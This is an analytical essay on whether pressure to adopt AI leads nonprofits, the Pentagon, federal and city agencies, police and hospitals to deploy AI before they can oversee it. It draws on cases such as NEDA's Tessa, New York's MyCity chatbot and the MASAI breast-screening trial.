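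The Tessa case shows little sign of the fear-of-obsolescence argument. The closest thing is a line in the same email describing the change as "an evolution, not a revolution" in an "ever-changing landscape", but the changes the email went on to list were legal ones. Tessa is a case of premature adoption, because people with a dangerous illness were using a version that nobody had tested on them, but it is poor evidence that warnings about falling behind cause such mistakes. NEDA may not even have known it had adopted generative AI, much like the small nonprofits Hayes described, whose software gains AI features through updates.

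The old helpline was failing people too. Someone who waits 11 days for a reply might be better off with a scripted chatbot that gives sound information immediately. One volunteer, Faith Fischetti, asked why NEDA could not have both a chatbot to screen people and humans to talk to them.

### Starting with the counselors

The Dutch nonprofit 113 Suicide Prevention started with tools for its counselors. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) report in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* that counselors found difficult chats took longer and could give them writer's block. Researchers from the helpline and two Dutch research institutions built a system that showed counselors the most similar situations from past chats, then evaluated whether it helped. The counselor still wrote every reply, so a bad suggestion would reach a trained person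 before it could reach someone in crisis.

A later study, *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, compared AI models on 253 of the helpline's counseling chats to find out whether software could give counselors useful feedback. Motivational interviewing is a method in which counselors help people voice their own reasons for change, and the models had to recognize when this was happening. Neither study was designed to measure whether people in crisis did better, and a tool that needs a counselor in every chat would not have solved NEDA's staffing problem.

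Eating disorder researchers in Australia have taken a chatbot for patients through similar stages. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a scripted program for people waiting for treatment. They co-designed it and checked that users found it acceptable before running a randomized trial. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* lists that trial among those that have demonstrated efficacy. It also reports high satisfaction with JEM, another scripted chatbot, during its first six months of public use, but that evaluation had no control group and relied on users who answered a survey.

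Tessa had passed its early tests too. Staged testing protects people only while they are using the version that was tested, and the vendor changed Tessa afterward.

### How many nonprofits use AI, and how many have a policy?

The most representative survey of nonprofits about AI is probably the one in *AI with Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025), written for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, because 51% of the nonprofits contacted replied. Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness* summarizes a survey of people who work in or with American and Canadian nonprofits. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* covers a survey by Virtuous, which sells fundraising software. For Britain, Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) and ICAEW's *Bridging the gap* report results from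 the annual Charity Digital Skills Report.

| Survey | Responses | Use AI | Have an AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSoup and Tapp Network, 2024 | 1,321 | Up to 73% | At most 20% |
| Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2025 | 451 | Almost two-thirds | No overall figure |
| Faunalytics' summary, 2025 | 850 | 76% | 7% |
| Virtuous, 2026 | 346 | 92% | Just over half |
| Charity Digital Skills Report (UK), 2026 | 807 | 79% | About 49% |

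The TechSoup figure for use includes organizations where one or two people were only trying to learn. People interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the higher figures for use are probably too high. The figures for policies vary too much for growth alone to explain.

In TechSoup's report, 66% of generative AI users worked at organizations with budgets over $1 million, and 34% at smaller ones. Writers sometimes present these figures as the adoption rates of large and small nonprofits, as NonProfit PRO's *2025 AI Benchmark Report* (2025) does. Comparing adoption rates requires the number of large and small organizations in the survey. TechSoup's report lists 771 large and 550 small, which would make large ones about 1.4 times as likely to use generative AI. But it also says that half of nonprofits have budgets under $500,000, which is hard to reconcile with only 550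 small organizations out of 1,321. If the two counts were accidentally swapped, the ratio would be about 2.7.

In Britain, nine in ten large charities used AI in 2025, compared with just under three in four small ones, according to Charity Times' *Gap in AI use between large and small charities ‘has now closed’*. The final 2026 report still showed large charities ahead, but by less. The gap in AI policies is much wider. Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* reports that almost four in five large charities have an AI policy or are developing one, compared with just over a third of small ones.

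The share of British charities with an AI policy also seems to have stopped growing. Amar (2026), in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*, reports that it was 16% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, which is almost the same as the 2026 figure, though the questions may have differed slightly. In 2026, 44% of charities were taking no action to manage the risks of AI.

A policy is a weak substitute for the ability to oversee AI. It can bar staff from pasting client records into a chatbot, but it can't show whether a tool gives bad advice. None of the published results shows how many nonprofits tested a tool before clients relied on it.

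Most current uses are fairly harmless. Among the AI users in Smith Arrillaga and colleagues' survey, 84% used it for communications, 63% for internal productivity and 61% for fundraising. A badly written newsletter does little more than embarrass a charity, but staff who draft donor letters with a public chatbot may expose private data. Uses closer to clients are less common. In TechSoup's survey, 21% of nonprofits were exploring or using chatbots and virtual assistants, and 13% were working with predictive tools.

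*Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Bridgespan and the technology network NTEN in which 70% of respondents felt that their organization was missing meaningful opportunities to use AI, but only 4% said that AI was meaningfully integrated into their work. If fear of falling behind were driving nonprofits to deploy AI recklessly, more of them would have integrated it by now. That fear can create bandwagon pressure, but lack of time seems to be holding many of these organizations back. Wong, Brine and their co-authors also say that not using AI can be a responsible choice.

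Charities could learn more about their clients before choosing a tool. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) found that only 6% of British charities had researched how the people they serve use AI, though many of those people may already be asking public chatbots questions.

### What funders pay for

Some nonprofit leaders feel pushed toward AI by the foundations that fund them. One told Smith Arrillaga and colleagues that if AI only helps funders "feel like they're providing something new", it harms the work. Another leader's organization, by contrast, kept AI out of its fundraising materials for fear of losing grants. But 83% of nonprofits said that none of their foundation funders had discussed AI with them, and at most 2% of foundations have a policy on whether grantees may use it.

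Of 209 foundations that answered, 90% gave grantees no money or other help with AI, and over a third of those said this was because few or no grantees had asked. The lack of requests is weak evidence that nonprofits don't need the help, because the Center for Effective Philanthropy found in 2018 that nonprofit chief executives often request what they think funders want to give. When Smith Arrillaga and colleagues asked nonprofits directly, 68% wanted basic AI education for staff, 63% wanted money for tools, 55% wanted technical training, and 50% wanted guidance on how AI affects the communities they serve. Testing and monitoring were not among the most common requests.

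Larger sums are available for building new AI tools. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues cite a $1 billion commitment in 2025 from funders including Bill Gates and Charles Koch. But an organization may have to prove that its tool works before anyone will fund it. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding* describes Visilant, a group that uses AI to screen patients. It struggled to raise money while developing and validating its model. Once it could show results with patients, its revenue rose from $100,000 in 2024 to $2 million, including $1.5 million from Google's philanthropic arm. Funders were right to want evidence, but Visilant needed money to produce it. A charity that merely buys a chatbot may find it even harder to get a grant for testing.

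Free software can make the problem worse, because a charity that pays nothing may skip the review that a purchase would have prompted. Cass charged NEDA nothing to run Tessa. TechSoup, which distributes discounted and donated software, says it has helped deliver more than a million licenses to nonprofits. Community Rebuilders, a Michigan homelessness charity in Wong, Brine and colleagues' report, obtained Microsoft's Copilot assistant through TechSoup for about 60 staff. The charity says Copilot saves more than 15 hours a week during fundraising campaigns, or roughly 15 minutes a week per person. The gain is modest, but drafting and administrative work is a sensible first use for a free AI license.

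Free tools that talk to clients are different, because someone has to keep reading what they write. Over six months, Tessa's researchers spent up to 60 hours reading transcripts and held eight one-hour meetings to discuss them. If all seven reviewers attended every meeting, the work took up to about 116 hours, or four and a half hours a week, not counting the time needed to make changes. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $6,000, which a foundation could pay. A helpline with 70,000 users could review a sample of its conversations instead of all of them. A generative chatbot would need more checking than Tessa's original scripts did, because an answer that reviewers have corrected once may be wrong again later.

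## Are public agencies and armed forces deploying AI before they can oversee it?

On January 9, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy, Department of War (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

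Hegseth did not estimate either risk. He called AI a "disruptive technology", but he based his case on military rivalry, not on Christensen's theory.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get vendors' newest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must report monthly on how quickly seven showcase projects deploy AI. One of them develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

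The 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with slow testing. If a vendor releases a new model every 60 days and a thorough test of a military use takes 90, each model would go into service before its test had finished, and a newer one would replace it before the results came in. A unit could avoid this by preparing automated tests in advance and running them on each new release. The rule therefore suits units that already have good tests and is difficult for others.

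Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", and his list includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that testing blocks progress, or that something blocks testing, such as a shortage of testers, in which case removing the obstacle would improve oversight. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports an equally unclear speech that month, in which Hegseth described barriers in several areas, including testing, as "operational risks" and promised to blow them up.

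A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute, including the department's own guidance on AI. It cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, because federal law requires that testing.

The department has moved more slowly than Hegseth promised. He said in January that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, later that month. Grok and ChatGPT arrived only on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. At least one check therefore remained under the strategy, though security testing shows whether a system protects data, not whether its answers are right.

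Use of GenAI.mil has grown much faster than the range of models it offers. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. That is about half of the department's three million personnel. Much of this use is office work, but some extends to military planning and combat operations.

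Hegseth's strategy also removes a check from outside the department. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts so that vendors could not impose narrower limits. Anthropic insisted on terms barring the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The department refused, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent reports that a federal district judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless" in August, and litigation over the designation continued in October. Whether or not a private company should decide how an army uses its tools, the department was removing this limit while its own oversight was understaffed.

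### A rival that is also adopting

The best argument for Hegseth's position is that an army, unlike a benefits office, has an enemy that can destroy it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), the strategy is based on the belief that the side that learns and fields AI fastest will win. On this view, having the best model matters less than using AI widely across the armed forces.

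China is certainly trying to adopt military AI. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the military wants AI in every domain of warfare. Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) uses procurement documents to show that the military is adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both sets of documents are weak evidence of how well the systems work.

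An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, a three-month lead in quality can vanish if the other side is better at putting AI to use. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, similarly warns that any American superiority in drones and other autonomous systems will be brief if adversaries field them and respond to countermeasures faster. Among other measures, it recommends controlled battlefield experimentation with allies, which would let an army learn quickly without giving up its checks.

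The argument that waiting is risky is much stronger for an army than for a hospital. A hospital can see how a tool performs for its rivals and then buy it from the same vendor, but an army cannot. An army that discovers in the first week of a war that it is behind may have no time to catch up.

But the argument supports fast adoption of AI that works, and only testing can show which AI works. A faulty targeting system can kill civilians or an army's own soldiers, and an enemy may learn how to fool it. The department made a similar point in the plan it adopted in 2022 for "Responsible AI", its term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The plan's premise was that good testing would speed up adoption, because soldiers hesitate to rely on tools they don't trust.

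AI is already part of American combat operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or one every 86 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes checking each target, the work would take about 167 hours, so seven people would have to be checking at all times. An army has enough people for this, but it has to train them and give them the authority to reject targets before the campaign starts.

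Critics of the strategy doubt that speed will bring victory. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung point to the sensors of the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, which the Viet Cong defeated with fairly simple countermeasures. They also cite an audit of the 1991 Gulf War. Contractors had advertised one laser-guided bomb per target, but the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. These are good reasons to test vendors' claims, though they don't show that an army would be safe without the technology. Abou-Elias and Hartung go too far when they write that the Pentagon measures success only by the rate of adoption, because Hegseth also ordered measures of AI's impact on missions.

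### Three of ten positions

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Defense Department oversees its use of AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Its Chief Digital and AI Office sets policy on Responsible AI, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out.

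Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The ten included an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the audit, adds that officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring. The ratio of three people to 378 uses exaggerates the problem, because the services have their own oversight staff.

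The services, however, were relying on the central office for coordination. The council that brings them together on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed competing work. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting examples of good practice while building its own oversight. The council now meets again, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. Of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

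GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarizes the answers:

| Question about the selected use | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
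| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Are there oversight bodies in guidance? | Nine had set them up or begun to |

GAO acknowledged that ten uses out of at least 378 can't represent the department. But a respondent who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system is in the same position as the hospital officials who answered "don't know" about their own models. A Marine Corps official said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the most dangerous uses are likely to be. The Air Force reported that vendors would not disclose enough about their models' data and design, which makes it harder to predict when a model will fail.

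The department agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but GAO still lists both as open. The department had made a similar promise about an earlier GAO recommendation, to finish identifying which of its staff work on AI, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

The department's oversight of AI was already weak before Hegseth signed his strategy to speed up adoption. The council had stopped meeting more than a year earlier, and GAO collected the survey answers between June and August 2025. In 2024, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the Chief Digital and AI Office was overdue in producing its AI policy and a plan for adopting AI. The strategy may have made things worse by adding new uses, but nobody has published a comparable survey from after January 2026.

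In August 2025 the department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office from directly under the deputy secretary to the research and engineering branch. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work much more quickly and focus on delivering AI. But he was describing delivery rather than oversight, where the vacancies were.

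### Fewer people to test weapons

The department has also cut Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent office that checks whether new weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number had risen to 45 by September. The number of weapons programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some programs had finished testing or ended.

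GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee even its remaining programs. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on programs outside their expertise and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO identified an increased risk but did not report that any faulty weapon had reached troops.

Hegseth justified the cuts with projected savings of $300 million a year, not with a fear of falling behind on AI. Six months later he defended faster weapons buying in terms much closer to the AI strategy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a better one too late. That is often true in wartime, but commanders need to know an imperfect weapon's faults, and the testing office is supposed to find them.

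### The rules for civilian agencies

The White House has told civilian agencies to adopt AI quickly, but with safeguards. In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of its Office of Management and Budget, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to remove barriers to AI and to appoint chief AI officers who would promote it. Agencies also had to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A tool that helps decide who receives a benefit would count, even if an employee makes the final decision.

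The required practices for high-impact AI are:

- testing before deployment;
- an impact assessment, which someone who did not help develop the system must review;
- monitoring after launch;
- training for the staff who use the system;
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- a way for people to appeal decisions, when appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

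This list covers most of what an agency needs to oversee AI. It also addresses the common excuse that a vendor won't show its code. In that case, the agency must test the system from outside, for example by sending it questions and examining the answers.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. Systems already in use could keep running until then, but agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by the deadline. The White House therefore let agencies use AI for up to a year before overseeing it, but it set a date by which oversight had to be in place. Leaders who promise to build oversight at some point could also set a deadline.

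Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and the minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. The rules therefore do not cover many of the military systems whose errors would be deadliest.

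### Which agencies met the deadline?

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied by April 3. These are some of the results in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | Situation in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from deployment |
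| NASA | Reported compliance, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one remaining deployed use did not yet comply |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

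Veterans Affairs is the most encouraging case because it has so many AI uses at stake, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. GAO had earlier reported that the department struggled to comply with federal AI policy and to hire AI staff. The deadline seems to have helped, since the department pulled back four systems. The completed forms show that the department answered the questions, but not how good its tests were.

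The agencies that did not reply may have carried out their checks without publishing them. The Department of Homeland Security had also been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But its lack of a reply matters most, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces or other biometric data against a database, and a false match could lead them to detain the wrong person.

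Agencies that missed the 2026 deadline had in effect had two years to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued its version of the rules.

Reclassifying a system can be an honest correction or a way to avoid the rules. The Energy Department listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant as high-impact at one of its laboratories and later dropped that label. This is reasonable if staff use Copilot to summarize meetings, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed use, and it becomes high-impact once someone relies on it for a decision about a person's rights.

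Agencies blame their slow progress mainly on poor data, old IT systems and too few people with AI skills, rather than on fear. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that the barriers they named in 2025, when they had to publish plans for complying with Vought's memo, were much the same as a year before. These problems slow testing as well as adoption. Of about two dozen large agencies, nine had published neither a plan nor a strategy.

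The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, signed deals under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI offer agencies their models for $1 or less for a year. A $1 model, like a free chatbot at a charity, may get less scrutiny than an expensive one. But the agency also launched USAi, a service where other agencies can compare and test models.

In 2026 GAO reported that the General Services Administration and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs did not require staff to collect lessons learned from buying AI, such as which testing terms to put in a contract. If one agency discovers a bad clause, others may therefore still agree to it.

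Civilian agencies cannot lose their work to a faster competitor, so the pressure on them to adopt AI comes mainly from a White House instruction. Vought's stated reasons for the instruction were better services, value for taxpayers and American leadership in AI. Only the last resembles a fear of falling behind, and it concerns the country rather than the agency.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

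City governments don't have to follow Vought's rules. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about rules and permits. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on the city's web pages. Mayor Eric Adams announced it along with a plan for using AI across the city government, and called the technology a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

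In March 2024 The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses they could do things that are illegal in New York. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. Owners who followed this advice could have been fined, workers could have lost wages, and tenants could have lost a home.

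Adams said he adopted the chatbot to improve service, and there is little sign that he feared the city would become obsolete. He did want New York to lead other cities, which is a milder form of the same pressure. The checks at launch were weak. The site labeled the chatbot a test version and warned that its answers might be wrong, but reporters found the errors by asking ordinary questions. A city lawyer could have found them first by checking its answers to the 50 most common questions.

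Afterward, the city strengthened its warnings but kept the chatbot running, although it had the authority to shut the service down. NEDA, by contrast, had shut down Tessa within a day. Adams argued that technology has to be put into real use to fix its problems, and that only fearful people would abandon it. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot functionally unusable and said he would end it to save money.

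New York City adopted its MyCity chatbot prematurely, because people could act on its legal advice before the city had shown that the advice was sound. The city called the chatbot a pilot but left it open to every business owner in New York for more than two years. This shows why the federal exemption for pilots needs limits on scale and duration.

### A football match that never took place

AI misled West Midlands Police, in England, without the force launching an AI system. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on a police assessment of the risk of disorder, whose evidence included a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, two clubs that had never played each other.

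Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told Members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

Copilot is the kind of tool someone opens to finish a report sooner, and nobody has suggested that the force used it for fear of being left behind. The force's checks failed at every stage, although looking up West Ham's past results would have exposed the error. The force's leader did not know that AI had contributed to the evidence, so he could not have asked how staff were checking it.

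The consequences were serious, but the chatbot was only part of the cause. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the assessment and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support the decision it already preferred. That made the force less likely to check a false match that suited its argument. Police forces made mistakes like this before AI, but a chatbot can take only seconds to produce a convincing false detail that supports what they already think.

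This use of Copilot might not count as high-impact under the American definition, because its output was only one item in a longer assessment, but it still helped to keep several thousand people out of a stadium. Requiring staff to trace every factual claim to its source would have caught it where a list of approved high-impact systems would not.

### Failures that began with savings and fraud

The worst failures of automation in government came before the current AI boom and had other causes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a budget measure to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared people's benefit claims with their annual income from tax records and averaged that income over the year's 26 fortnights.

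Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count them as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight they were out of work, and demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that the method was unlawful.

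The Dutch childcare benefits scandal grew out of a campaign against fraud. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, often over small paperwork errors, and ordered many to repay all the support they had received. The tax authority used a model to choose which claims to investigate, and Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

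Officials in both countries wanted to save money or catch fraud, which was reason enough to automate without warnings about becoming obsolete. Robodebt used averaging rather than AI. Even if leaders stopped hearing that they must adopt AI or be left behind, agencies with tight budgets would still have strong reasons to automate decisions about poor people, who often lack the time or money to appeal. An agency's safeguards therefore need to work whatever its reason for adopting a system.

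### School districts that held back

Some public bodies have deliberately slowed their adoption of AI. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students.

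The New York and Los Angeles school districts had both reversed earlier decisions about AI. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched a chatbot called Ed to advise students and parents, but its developer, AllHere, ran out of money, and the district switched the chatbot off about three months after launch.

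Their decisions show that organizations can resist bandwagon pressure. Adopting AI slowly is also less dangerous for a school district than for an army. Parents can choose a charter or private school, but few are likely to leave because the local school has no chatbot. Any harm would fall mainly on students, who might miss out on useful tutoring or practice with tools they will need at work.

The limits will be hard to enforce, because students have phones and AI is built into ordinary search engines and word processors. They may also widen the gap between children whose parents can supervise their AI use at home and children whose parents can't. A district can reduce that harm by using the pause to run trials, giving an approved tutoring tool to randomly chosen schools and comparing their results with those of other schools. Los Angeles would have to exempt the trial schools from its moratorium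 to do this.

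## When does waiting do more harm than haste?

A hospital's delay in deciding whether to use AI can harm patients much more than a school district's pause harms pupils, who may miss some useful tutoring. Several trials now give a rough idea of how much patients can lose.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that delay does harm comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In the standard Swedish program, two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard or to a version in which AI sorted the images by risk (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

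Screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 women screened without it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That is one more cancer for roughly every 700 women screened, with almost the same rate of false positives. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which matters a great deal in a region that cannot fill its radiology posts.

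On these figures, a program that screens 100,000 women a year and delays such a system by a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. It is harder to say how many of those women the delay would harm, because some would have their cancer found at the next screening and others have a cancer that would never have caused them problems.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, to find out whether AI was catching dangerous cancers sooner. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The lead author and several news reports presented this as a 12% reduction, but a gap of 11 cases could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met that standard.

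Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. Delay probably harms some women, but nobody can yet measure that harm in lives lost.

The developers tested the system thoroughly before the trial, using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries to train and test it. The researchers then checked safety after the first 80,033 women and published the results in 2023. Screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, so women in the AI group benefited while the trial was still running. A region that adopted the system at that point took on a little more risk than one that waited for the interval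 cancer results in January 2026, but got the system more than two years earlier.

Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In it, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the bar to getting started is rather low, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. In the announcement published by ecancer, she asked for caution, tested tools and continuous monitoring. Both statements make sense for a Swedish region with the same equipment as the trial. But the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere that buys a different product can't assume the same result. Earlier mammography software, sold for the same purpose, spread for years without improving accuracy.

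### A sepsis alert that staff answered

Sepsis can kill within hours, so there is more reason to adopt a good sepsis alert quickly than a screening tool. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis alert called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. The hospital had started in the emergency department and extended the system to its other medical and surgical units about five months later.

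Clinicians there could question the developers in training sessions and ask for changes to the alerts. Because clinicians were reluctant to act on predictions they could not check at the bedside, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. This shortened the warning time but produced alerts that staff would act on. Across five hospitals, staff evaluated 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts, most of them within three hours. At one large health system using Epic's sepsis model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

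Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, Nature Medicine) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved about one in 30 of the patients who received it.

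Faster responses may not have caused the whole difference in deaths. The study was prospective, meaning it was planned before the results came in, but it did not assign patients at random and had no comparison group treated without TREWS. A patient whose alert went unanswered for three hours may have been on a short-staffed ward or had confusing symptoms, and either could raise the risk of death with or without the software. The result is good evidence that patients do better when staff respond quickly, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

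A hospital that waits for a better sepsis alert may already have an older one. The hospital in Henry and colleagues' study had previously used an alert that applied fixed rules, which clinicians found irritating. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death after hospitals introduced them. The harm of waiting for TREWS therefore depends on how much better it is than the older alert. Henry and colleagues could not measure that difference because the hospital had no records of the old alerts.

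### Notes that write themselves

AI note-taking tools, often called scribes, spread before anyone had tested them in a randomized trial. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes UCLA's trial, published in November 2025, as the first rigorous evidence on a technology that thousands of facilities were already using.

UCLA researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes or continue their usual practice for two months. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Nabla users saved an average of 41 seconds per note, and physicians without AI saved 18, so the tool accounts for about 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which may have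 diluted the effect.

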